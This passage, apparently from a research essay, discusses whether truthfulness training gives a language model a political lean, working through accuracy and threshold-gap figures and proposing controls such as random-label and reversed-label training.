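| After training, outcome 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| After training, outcome 2 | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 80% on both sides in either outcome. In outcome 1, the model has become better at telling true from false and treats the two sides alike. In outcome 2, it has the same threshold gap of 0.76 as the model in the earlier example of equal accuracy, so it has also become more likely to accept claims that help the left as true. With 400 claims in each set, the margin of error for that gap would be about ±0.15.

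The researchers should test value statements separately. If truth training made the model agree more with left-wing values, but the model still held left-wing and right-wing factual claims to the same standard, that would suggest an association learned in pretraining, since no set of facts about orangutans or the British Museum implies a view on the death penalty.

Researchers should also train copies of the model on the same facts with random labels and with reversed ones. If the lean appeared with random labels, learning the truth couldn't be the cause. If reversing the labels reversed the lean, the model would be connecting truth, or something that accompanies it in the data, with one political side. Repeating the experiment with several model families would show whether only one of them makes this connection. To test Hagendorff's argument, researchers could train other copies only to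 be harmless, which would separate the effect of honesty from that of the developer's values.
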